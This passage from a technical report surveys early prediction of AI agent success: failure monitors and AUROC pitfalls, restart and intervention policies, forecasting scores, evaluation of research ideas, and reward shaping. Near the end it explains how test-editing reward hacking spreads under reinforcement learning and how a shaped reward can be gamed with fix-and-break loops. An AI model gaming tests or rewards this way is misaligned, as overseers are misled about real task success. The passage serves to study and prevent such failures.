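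Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In one, an agent whose confidence fell below 80% during the run paused to reflect and make a new plan. In the other, the agent finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again after being told that its previous answer was probably wrong. With two models on all three benchmarks, restarting gave more correct answers than replanning for a similar number of steps. Restarting suits research, where a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it, better than tasks where an agent may do harm during the run, such as by deleting the wrong files.

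### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can have a high AUROC without detecting anything about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two repair tasks from Django, a tool for building websites. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor would have a high AUROC on these attempts even if it ignored the run and gave every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk.

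There are ten failed runs and ten successful ones, which make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong. In the other 18, both runs are from the same task and their scores tie, so

pooled AUROC = (81 + 18 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90

Within each task, the predictor gives every attempt the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50. Its scores show which tasks are harder but not which attempts at a task will fail.

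In this small example, 18% of the pairs compare two runs of the same task. In a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, the share was about 0.07%, so pooled AUROC hardly tests whether a predictor can distinguish good and bad attempts at one task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC on large collections of repeated runs. The agents in the first set used Llama 3 models, and those in the second used the stronger Qwen3-Coder:

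| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, ignoring the run | Llama 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns | Llama 3 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour in the first 20 turns | Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| EarlyEval before the first step | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| EarlyEval at the end of the run | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

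Within-task AUROC was mostly between 0.50 and 0.55 across the early monitors tested. Probes on activations averaged about 0.51 on two further models, and for one of these the data ruled out values above roughly 0.55. Ruan and colleagues, by contrast, found an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round in their best case. They tested their probes on tasks that were not in the training data, but a probe could still have learned the general signs of a hard task. Their models and environments were also very different, so the conflict will remain unresolved until someone measures within-task AUROC in their setting.

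The finding is less of a problem for EarlyEval's original purpose, which is to estimate an agent's total score, because knowing which tasks are hard legitimately helps with that. But if many of its predictions rest on what earlier agents found hard, its estimates for new agents will be too close to the earlier agents' scores, which fits its tendency to underrate the best agents.

### When the run itself gives a warning

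Later steps do provide some evidence about the particular run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the same 63,657 Llama runs from the first turn to the tenth, and within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Failures are also easier to predict in weaker agents. Among 17 models on another benchmark, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Monitors that work well on small or old models may therefore be poor at predicting the failures of current ones.

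One reply to the criticism is to train a predictor on pairs of runs from the same task, one successful and one failed, so that difficulty can't explain the difference. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to train a monitor, and raised no alarms in the first 20 steps. When an alarm led the agent to restart with a better plan, the success rate of a Qwen3.6 model on SWE-bench Verified rose from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch reached only 66.8%, so most of the gain came from how the agent restarted.

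Precog-RM is a stronger reply, because Gill and colleagues measured AUROC within each task and found values of up to 0.95. Those values are for complete runs, so they show that an agent's actions and the responses to them contain enough information to tell success from failure, but not that this information is available early in a run. The method also needs at least one success and one failure on the same task, which a team will have if it repeats tasks many times but not if a customer brings a new task.

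The early steps of a failed run are also hard to label. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, argue that labeling them all as failures is misleading, since a successful run may begin with the same steps. They had an AI model find the first critical error that the agent never corrected, and counted every earlier step as on track. The model's choice was within one step of a human's in 80% of the runs they checked.

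Labelling runs by their final result trains a predictor to forecast failure, while labelling them by their first error trains it to detect mistakes already made. If 100 runs share the same error-free beginning and 40 of them later fail, the first predictor would correctly forecast a 40% risk of failure after that beginning, and the second would correctly find no error yet. The forecast is useful for deciding how much money to set aside for retries, and error detection is useful for deciding when to step in.

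### Stopping a run or choosing another task

Knowing how hard a task is helps people decide whether to attempt it, which model to use and how much to spend. It is little help in deciding whether to stop one attempt and start another, because the next attempt will face the same difficulty. To decide that, a monitor has to recognise whether the current attempt is going worse than a typical attempt at the same task.

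Stopping a run partway and starting over saves money only if the run is much less likely to succeed than a new attempt, because part of the run's cost has already been spent. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds half the time, so that solving the task from scratch costs $20 on average. An agent is halfway through an attempt, with $5 still to spend and a chance q of success. Finishing the attempt, and starting over if it fails, costs an average of 5 + (1 − q) × 20 dollars, which is less than $20 whenever q is above 25%. Stopping therefore saves money only if the monitor's forecast has fallen from 50% to below 25%.

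Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses of prediction by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, an agent that took tasks in rotation solved 53 of 500. An agent that started with the tasks where another model's success rate was highest relative to the tokens needed solved 167. Knowing its own success rates in advance would have raised this only to 173. However, the token counts came from the agent's own finished runs, and a team starting fresh would have to estimate them.

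Stopping doubtful runs was much less useful than choosing tasks well. On a second model, a policy that only stopped runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, and adding a monitor to the task-choosing policy made no clear difference. In simulations of monitors of different quality, stopping runs after five turns started to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. The goal in these replays was to solve as many different tasks as possible, so the thresholds may not apply to a team that needs one particular task done and can't switch to an easier one.

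Some teams report savings from much weaker signals. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to estimate an agent's risk of failure from its three latest actions. At step 5, their AUROC, pooled across tasks, was about 0.64. On 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5% and let 99% of the successful runs continue. But this result depends on only nine stopped runs, six failing and three successful.

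On a harder benchmark, the same monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24%, but it also stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. That trade is worthwhile only for a team that has other tasks to spend the savings on. Liang and colleagues also show that using a more accurate monitor can raise costs. On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the much larger Claude Opus 5 ranked failures best of all the monitors, with an AUROC of 0.75. But its judgements cost $127, compared with $0.44 for the small models, and raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

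### Calibration across a run

Choosing which of ten runs to stop requires only a ranking, but the $10 example requires a probability, because the decision changes at 25%. AUROC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, since halving every forecast leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. In the study by Li and colleagues, agents stated an average confidence of 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of their runs succeeded.

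Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a trajectory proper score, which compares the forecast at every step with the final outcome:

score = w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y)

Here F_t is the forecast of success at step t, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the weights w add up to 1. S is a rule that gives the best expected result to an honest forecast. A common choice is the squared error, (F − Y)², for which lower is better. If the true chance of success is q, the expected squared error is

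q(1 − q) + (F − q)²

and it is smallest when F equals q. If every run had a 31% chance, an agent that always said 77% would have an expected error of 0.43, twice the 0.21 for one that said 31%.

Raghu and colleagues normally give early steps more weight, because mistakes there can affect everything that follows. In a run of four steps, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the run succeeds, a forecaster who says 50%, 60%, 80% and 95% has a weighted error of 0.16, while one who stays at 50% for three steps and then says 100% has an error of 0.23. The second forecaster's final forecast is better, but the overall score is worse because the forecaster recognised the success too late to be of much use.

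The method can be extended to runs that reach a fixed step limit, but it doesn't cover runs that a monitor stops because they look likely to fail. A team can check the monitor's forecasts the same way it would audit a release rule, by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue to the end.

### When an alarm ruins a good run

A system can interrupt a doubtful run and try to correct the agent instead of stopping the run. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a critic, a small model trained to predict failure, which had an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its instructions. On a set of 100 questions, these interruptions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 percentage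 points with the same critic.

The effect depends on how many failing runs the interruptions rescue and how many good ones they ruin. If p is the agent's usual failure rate, r the share of failures rescued and d the share of successes ruined, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interrupting runs raises the success rate only if p, the share of runs that would otherwise fail, is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that interruption rescues and d is the share of good runs it ruins. If r is 20% and d is 10%, interruption raises the success rate by 5 percentage points for an agent that fails half the time, but lowers it by 4 for one that fails 20% of the time.

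Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before using a critic. In a simulated household where Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, they estimated r at 12% and d at 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings produced a gain of 2.8 points.

A trial this small can give only a rough answer, because an agent that fails 89% of 50 tasks succeeds on only five or six, and d has to be estimated from those. Luck also affects both rates. Even without a critic, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would turn half its failures into successes on a second attempt, and half its successes into failures. Repeating the runs with the critic switched off would show how much of r and d is due to chance.

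The critic's AUROC may also overstate how well it predicted individual runs. Its test data came from only 21 tasks, so it may have scored well partly by identifying the hard tasks. A critic that relied on task difficulty would interrupt good and bad attempts at a hard task equally often. But that can't explain why the same critic harmed one model so much more than another. Vasudev and colleagues also calculated that even perfect prediction would have gained only 4 to 8 points, because agents often handle corrections badly.

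*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions that use the same number of attempts. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of one such action, a review, with a randomised experiment inside each run. Whenever a customer-service agent was about to use a tool, the experiment randomly determined whether a reviewer would check the action first. Comparing the final results after checked and unchecked actions shows where a check helps, even if nobody can predict which runs will fail. Reviews improved success for several kinds of order handling. On a second benchmark, their effect varied with the agent and the skill involved, so a team would need to repeat the experiment with its own agent.

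## Scoring forecasts and research ideas before results arrive

Some work produces no partial results to examine. If an agent forecasts in December 2026 that a treaty has a 30% chance of being in force by 2030, nothing that happens the following week will show whether 30% was a good answer. A research proposal also has no results to judge until somebody carries it out. People still have to decide which forecasters to trust and which projects to fund, so they look for ways to score the forecast or the proposal itself.

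### The Brier score

A forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known. Forecasts are then usually scored by the squared error from the previous section, which forecasters call the Brier score. For a stated probability f it is (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one event happens and two others don't. Forecaster A gave them chances of 90%, 70% and 20%, which score 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, an average of 0.18. Forecaster B gave them 60%, 50% and 40%, for an average of 0.19. A scores slightly better despite the large error on the second event, because B's forecasts all stayed close to 50%.

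The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced the Brier Index, an easier-to-read version of the Brier score calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. At the time, superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103, which convert to about 71 and 68.

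### Scoring against the crowd

The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, asks AI models and people about future events. Some of its questions, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by 10%, come from databases. Forecasters answer these for eight time ranges, from 7 days to 10 years, so evaluators soon learn how good a forecaster is at short range but must wait years to learn whether that skill extends further.

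Other questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and from similar sites. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) score forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the day before, reasoning that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Crowds are also fairly accurate before then. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the community on one large forecasting site averaged a Brier score of 0.127 over the life of its questions.

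That analysis also found that the community was less accurate on questions where it changed its forecast more. Sound forecasts would show the same pattern, so this finding alone doesn't show that updating does harm. More uncertain questions have both higher expected movement and higher expected Brier scores. By Augenblick and Rabin's result, a question that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25, and its expected Brier score at the start is also 0.25. For a question that starts at 5%, both figures are about 0.05.

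If the crowd's latest forecast c is the true chance of the event, the earlier formula for expected squared error gives an expected final score of c(1 − c) + (f − c)². The first term is the same for everybody who answers the question, so the interim score, (f − c)², ranks forecasters as their final scores will on average. If the crowd is wrong, the interim ranking can be wrong too. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the market says 50%. One forecaster copies the market and another says 80%:

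| | Copier (50%) | Dissenter (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Interim score, market still at 50% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Interim score, market has risen to 70% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Expected final score | 0.25 | 0.16 |

A forecaster who correctly disagrees with the market looks worse until the market moves toward their view, which could take most of the decade on a ten-year question. If the crowd never notices what the forecaster got right, the forecaster gets no credit until the question resolves.

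Copying is a practical problem because models on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard receive the current market forecast along with the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the leaderboard's code, the benchmark scores resolved market questions by subtracting the market's squared error from each forecaster's, so a forecaster who repeats the market price has an adjusted score of zero. The leaderboard then rescales zero to an index of about 72, and the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 to 75.6. An index of 72 therefore shows no skill beyond reading the price, although it looks far better than 50.

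The superforecasters' lead over the copier is based on only 57 resolved market questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems have answered different ones. Adjusting for difficulty makes the two sets more comparable, but it can't show how the superforecasters would have done on the newer questions.

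### Checking whether forecasts agree with each other

A forecaster's answers to related questions have to be consistent, and anyone can check this immediately, without a crowd's forecasts for comparison. Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance in an election that one of them must win. A trader could sell the model a bet on each candidate for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out only $1 whoever wins.

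Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that such a trader could guarantee. In their version the price moves as the trader bets, so the profit is smaller. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of a and its opposite a probability of b, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

When a and b add up to 100%, V is zero. V is 0.04 for the two candidates each at 60%, and 0.01 for answers of 50% and 60%, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but their V is 0.057. An error of that size matters more near certainty, because an answer of 89% implies an 11% chance of the opposite, eleven times the stated 1%.

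There are ten such checks, including the rule of conserved expected evidence from the start of this report. If a forecaster gives a drug a 50% chance of passing its trial, a 70% chance of approval if it passes and a 10% chance if it fails, the overall chance of approval must be 40%. A forecaster who says 55% has at least one of the four numbers wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They took forecasters built on eight models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o1-preview, and compared their consistency with their Brier scores on questions that resolved in mid-2024. The more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while others carried little information about accuracy. Because the models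 differed greatly in ability, the high correlations show that the checks can separate strong forecasters from weak ones, but are weaker evidence that they can separate two strong ones.

Forecasts can also be consistent and wrong. Someone who relies on an outdated poll and calculates every answer correctly from it will pass all ten checks. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until they agreed. This improved its results on the checks it had adjusted for, but not on other checks, and its accuracy did not improve. The reason may be that making forecasts consistent adds no knowledge about the event. For example, changing the two candidates from 60% each to 50% each improves the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25 whoever wins, but the forecaster has learned nothing about the election. Consistency and accuracy probably go together because more capable models have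 more of both, so raising one need not raise the other.

Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The answers will show whether the relationship holds over several years as it did over a few months.

### Rewarding people for predicting other experts

Some questions never resolve, such as how many people would have died without a particular policy. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. For example, two groups of experts might answer the same question separately, with each person scored on how close they come to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this could produce honest answers because, if each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, its best strategy is to give the most accurate answer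 it can.

The inventors of reciprocal scoring tested it on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is better evidence than a correlation across forecasters, because random assignment rules out the possibility that better forecasters chose one method. But the test can't be repeated on the questions for which people most need the method, because those have no answers to check.

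The rule itself doesn't reward accuracy, so two groups that both answered 50% to everything would get perfect scores. It also discourages people from using what only they know. Suppose an expert has private evidence that the chance of an accident is 30%, but expects the other group's median to be 5%. If the median is 5%, reporting 30% gives a squared error of 0.0625, while reporting 5% gives zero. The danger is probably greatest in fields with a well-known conventional view, because everybody can predict that view whether or not they believe it.

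*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts of human extinction, where feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. It proposes using these scores alongside ordinary accuracy, and extending them to other judgements, such as which explanations are insightful and which measures would reduce risk the most. That seems sensible, so long as readers treat the result as a careful estimate of expert opinion.

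### Research ideas before and after execution

Reviewers of research proposals face a similar difficulty, because a proposal can be original and well argued and its method can still not work. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford studied this in two linked experiments.

In the first study, published in 2024, 49 researchers wrote ideas for projects on language models, and 79 reviewers compared them with AI-written ideas without knowing which were which. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

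For the second experiment, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*) recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without learning its source. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. 43 people completed a project, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

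These are the average scores, out of 10, for the same 43 ideas before and after execution:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores on each of the four measures, and all four differences were statistically significant. Overall, the AI ideas went from 0.8 points ahead to 0.6 behind. This is good evidence that they lost their lead, but weak evidence that they ended up worse. When each review is counted as separate evidence, the human ideas were significantly better after execution on every measure except novelty. But the four or five reviews of a paper all reflect the same strengths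 and faults, so it is fairer to count each idea once, and by that test no difference after execution was significant.

Si and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in the reviewers' comments. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which almost nobody had raised earlier. Changes to the plans explain little of the gap. For six AI ideas, the researchers carrying them out replaced the planned evaluations by human experts or native speakers with cheaper automatic ones, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

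Selection may also have contributed. The AI ideas had won a tournament that judged them on paper, and picking the best-looking of thousands of ideas favours those that look better than they are. Drug trials that stop early exaggerate benefits for the same reason. The human writers had no comparable pool to choose from.

Individual ideas' scores before execution were also poor predictors of their scores afterward. The correlation was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for the AI ideas' excitement scores. A funder who had picked the AI proposals rated most exciting would have done no better than chance, and perhaps worse.

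The experiment covered only 43 projects, all on ways of prompting language models, which take few resources to test. People spent 17% less time on average on the AI ideas than on the human ones, although reviewers rated the quality of the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about the same for both. The final outcome was still a reviewer's opinion of a four-page paper, so nobody yet knows which ideas other researchers will use.

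### Predicting results from past experiments

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the scores in these experiments are weak evidence about the quality of a current model's ideas. The supply of results has changed more clearly. Agents now run machine-learning experiments from start to finish, and each result can be used to train a model to predict the outcomes of later experiments. Si and colleagues had suggested training such predictors to filter ideas before anyone carries them out.

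*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested models' ability to rank proposed changes to how a language model is trained or run. It used more than 2,600 records of experiments from nine research settings, which had taken over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Giving the models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. This often helped more than switching to a different model or letting the model reason for longer.

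Lessons from three other language-model projects also helped a model choose among changes to Qwen3, reducing its "selection regret" by 78%. Regret is the difference in gain between the best available option and the chosen one. If the best change would have gained 5 points and the model had been picking one that gained 1, a 78% reduction would cut its regret from 4 points to about 0.9. When agents used these predictions over several rounds of research, the best gain they found increased by 11.6% with lessons from other settings and by 15.8% with lessons from the same setting.

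Other tests have models predict the result itself. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predicted an experiment's score from its description and from earlier experiments in the same project, along with their scores. Across 1,173 experiments, the scaled error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. It can't fall to zero, because two correct implementations of the same description can give different scores. Even an imperfect predictor saves money if it lets researchers skip experiments whose results are nearly certain.

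Knowing which results can be predicted is a separate skill from predicting them. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and some models did slightly better. Both also rated how predictable each question was. The experts were right on 80% of the questions they rated most predictable and 5% of those they rated least predictable, while the models' ratings did not track their accuracy. A laboratory could therefore act on the experts' confident predictions and run the other experiments, but it could not use the models' ratings this way.

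### Work that nobody can check quickly

METR's November 2026 update included a few tasks without clear, fast feedback. One was designing evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". An evaluation can evidently pass METR's bar and still not be worth using.

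METR's staff judged the designs before they were run, relying on expert opinion much as the reviewers of ideas did in the 2024 experiment. If scores for AI-written evaluations also fall more than scores for human-written ones once somebody runs them, the staff's ratings are too generous. The ratings could also be too harsh if an unfamiliar design would have proved valuable in use. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that with so few of these tasks, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

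Evidence from ordinary work supports this. OpenAI said that week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and none met the group's standard for employees.

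### How far foresight carries over

People who expect AI foresight to become useful can point out that researchers can train models and measure their progress on thousands of questions that have already resolved. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to small models, which learn from published benchmark results to predict which of two ideas will perform better. The gains across research settings show that what models learn this way can apply beyond the experiments they were trained on.

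Sceptics reply that resolved questions are a biased sample, because most are questions that somebody could settle quickly. A proposal for a new research direction, by contrast, is valuable partly because no past results resemble it. Tests on old questions may also overstate the models' forecasting ability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into a test in several ways, so a model may be recalling an answer that it seems to predict. Even without leaks, a good benchmark score may not translate into good real-world decisions.

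The evidence for and against early ratings concerns different kinds of work. The best results come from choosing among variations on familiar experiments. Judging a new kind of evaluation or a new research programme is a bigger step than moving from one language-model project to another. For such work, METR's results and the weak correlations found by Si and colleagues give little reason to rely on early ratings.

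A research group can measure this for its own work with the same kind of random audit used to check a release rule, as long as the sample includes proposals with low predicted scores. Otherwise the group will find out about the bad ideas it funded but miss the good ones it turned down.

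## Training and selecting agents on early scores

The records behind a forecast usually come from agents that nobody chose or trained for their early scores. If a team then selects agents for high early scores, or trains an agent to raise its early score, later runs will differ from those records, and the relationship between early score and outcome may no longer hold. Choosing among runs can only pick out behaviour that some run already shows, while training can make rare behaviour common.

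### Keeping the best half

Successive halving is a way of choosing among many candidates, such as different settings for an agent. Every candidate starts with a small budget. At each checkpoint the team drops the worse half and gives each survivor twice as much as it got in the previous stage, so every stage costs the same. With n candidates and a total budget B, each survivor gets

budget in this stage = B / (number of survivors × log₂ n)

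With eight agents and 24 hours, there are three stages of 8 hours. Each agent runs for 1 hour, the best four run for another 2, and the best two for another 4. Suppose they score as follows, where the brackets show what agent G would have scored if it had continued:

| Agent | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 58 | 60 |
| B | 44 | 60 | 66 |
| C | 40 | 55 | dropped |
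| D | 36 | 48 | dropped |
| E | 30 | dropped | |
| F | 26 | dropped | |
| G | 20 | dropped (52) | (85) |
| H | 12 | dropped | |

The team chooses B, although G would have beaten it by 19 points. A 3-hour first stage would have kept G in, since G ranks fourth by then, but the whole procedure would take 72 hours. If the budget stays at 24 hours, a 3-hour first stage leaves room for only four candidates, and a random choice of four would leave G out half the time.

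*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) analyses successive halving for cases where every score eventually settles but nobody knows how fast. With only that assumption, no checkpoint can rule out a slow starter or confirm a winner. Knowing how fast scores settle helps, because two agents' scores are in the right order once each is within less than half the final gap of its own final value. If a score after t hours is always within 40/t points of its final value, and two agents end 10 points apart, their order is certain after 8 hours. Early stages can be shorter, since the eventual winner only has to stay in the top half.

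In tests on choosing training settings for machine-learning models, the method typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than the alternatives. It fails when the ranking of the candidates changes after the checkpoint.

### How training spreads a rare exploit

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, and a program adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 cheats by editing the tests and always gets full marks, while honest runs get full marks 40% of the time. Before training, more than 99% of perfect scores are genuine, so the score is an excellent surrogate. If someone chooses the best of eight runs, the chance that any of the eight cheated is less than 1%.

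Suppose each round of training scales the shares of cheating and honest runs in proportion to their average rewards, and honest runs get no better. The ratio of cheating to honest runs then grows by a factor of 2.5 each round. After eight rounds, 60% of runs cheat, the average score has risen from 40% to 76%, and the rate of genuine success has fallen from 40% to 16%.

### Rewards for progress

An agent rewarded only at the end of a long run gets little information about which steps helped. According to Chen and colleagues, the reward signal per step gets sparser and noisier as tasks get longer. Developers therefore often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not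 penalized for driving away, so it drove in circles around the starting point.

Suppose a coding agent starts with a broken program. In each step, it can fix a broken program, break a working one, or submit a working one, which ends the run and adds 10 points to its score. Every step subtracts 1 point. The best plan is to fix the program and submit it, for a total of 8 points. If the developer adds a bonus of 3 points for every fix, the agent gains 1 point each time it breaks the program and fixes it again. With a limit of 100 steps, it scores highest by fixing the program, then breaking and fixing it another 49 times before submitting it.

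Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Let γ be 1, and let the potential be 0 for a broken program, 3 for a working one and 0 after submission. The agent now gains 3 for a fix, but loses 3 when it breaks the program or submits it.

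| Behaviour | Original reward | With a bonus for each fix | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix and submit | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| One loop, then submit | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 49 loops, then submit | −90 | 60 | −90 |

The totals in the last column match the original because the extra rewards telescope, meaning that each potential gained at one step cancels at the next. Over a run of T steps,

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

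If the potential is zero when the run ends, the only term left is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point. This shifts every plan's total by the same amount, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), this guarantee requires the γ in the formula to match the discount on the reward itself and the final potential to be zero. With a discount of 0.9, a fix adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and breaking the program one step later subtracts 3, which is worth 2.7 at the time of the fix. If a developer left out γ, the fix would add 3 and the break would still subtract only 2.7, so each loop would gain 0.3. A final potential above zero would reward the agent for stopping in a promising state. Potential-based shaping therefore gives feedback earlier, but a failed run keeps no partial credit for the progress it made.

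According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A natural choice of potential is a forecast of success, such as the M_t defined at the start of this report. Each step then earns the change in the forecast as reward. If the forecast is sound, these changes average zero for the agent's usual behaviour, and an action that does better than usual earns a positive reward.

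*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that rewarding each milestone only once prevents loops but can still favour the wrong plan. Suppose success is worth 10 points and a milestone is worth 3. An approach that skips the milestone and succeeds 50% of the time averages 5 points, while one that always reaches the milestone but succeeds only 30% of the time averages 6.

The guarantee covers only which plan is best, not how quickly training finds it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a running humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally, though developers could be less careful in setting the size of the rewards.

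### Reward models that score each step

Developers can also train a process reward model, which scores each step of a run. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) describes two ways to estimate these scores for agents: continuing the run several times from a given step to see how it ends, or training a model to predict the value of each action. With the first method, labeling a single run using eight continuations from each of 50 steps takes 400 further attempts, and each estimate can still have a standard error of 18 percentage points. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this approach unreliable, and infeasible for complex, long tasks.

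*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra attempts by comparing runs of the same task, as Precog-RM does. When several runs reach the same state, it averages the rewards they earn afterward and uses that average as the state's potential. An action earns credit when it moves the agent to a state with higher potential. An agent that opens the right cabinet and then wanders off still gets credit for opening it, if other runs succeeded from there.

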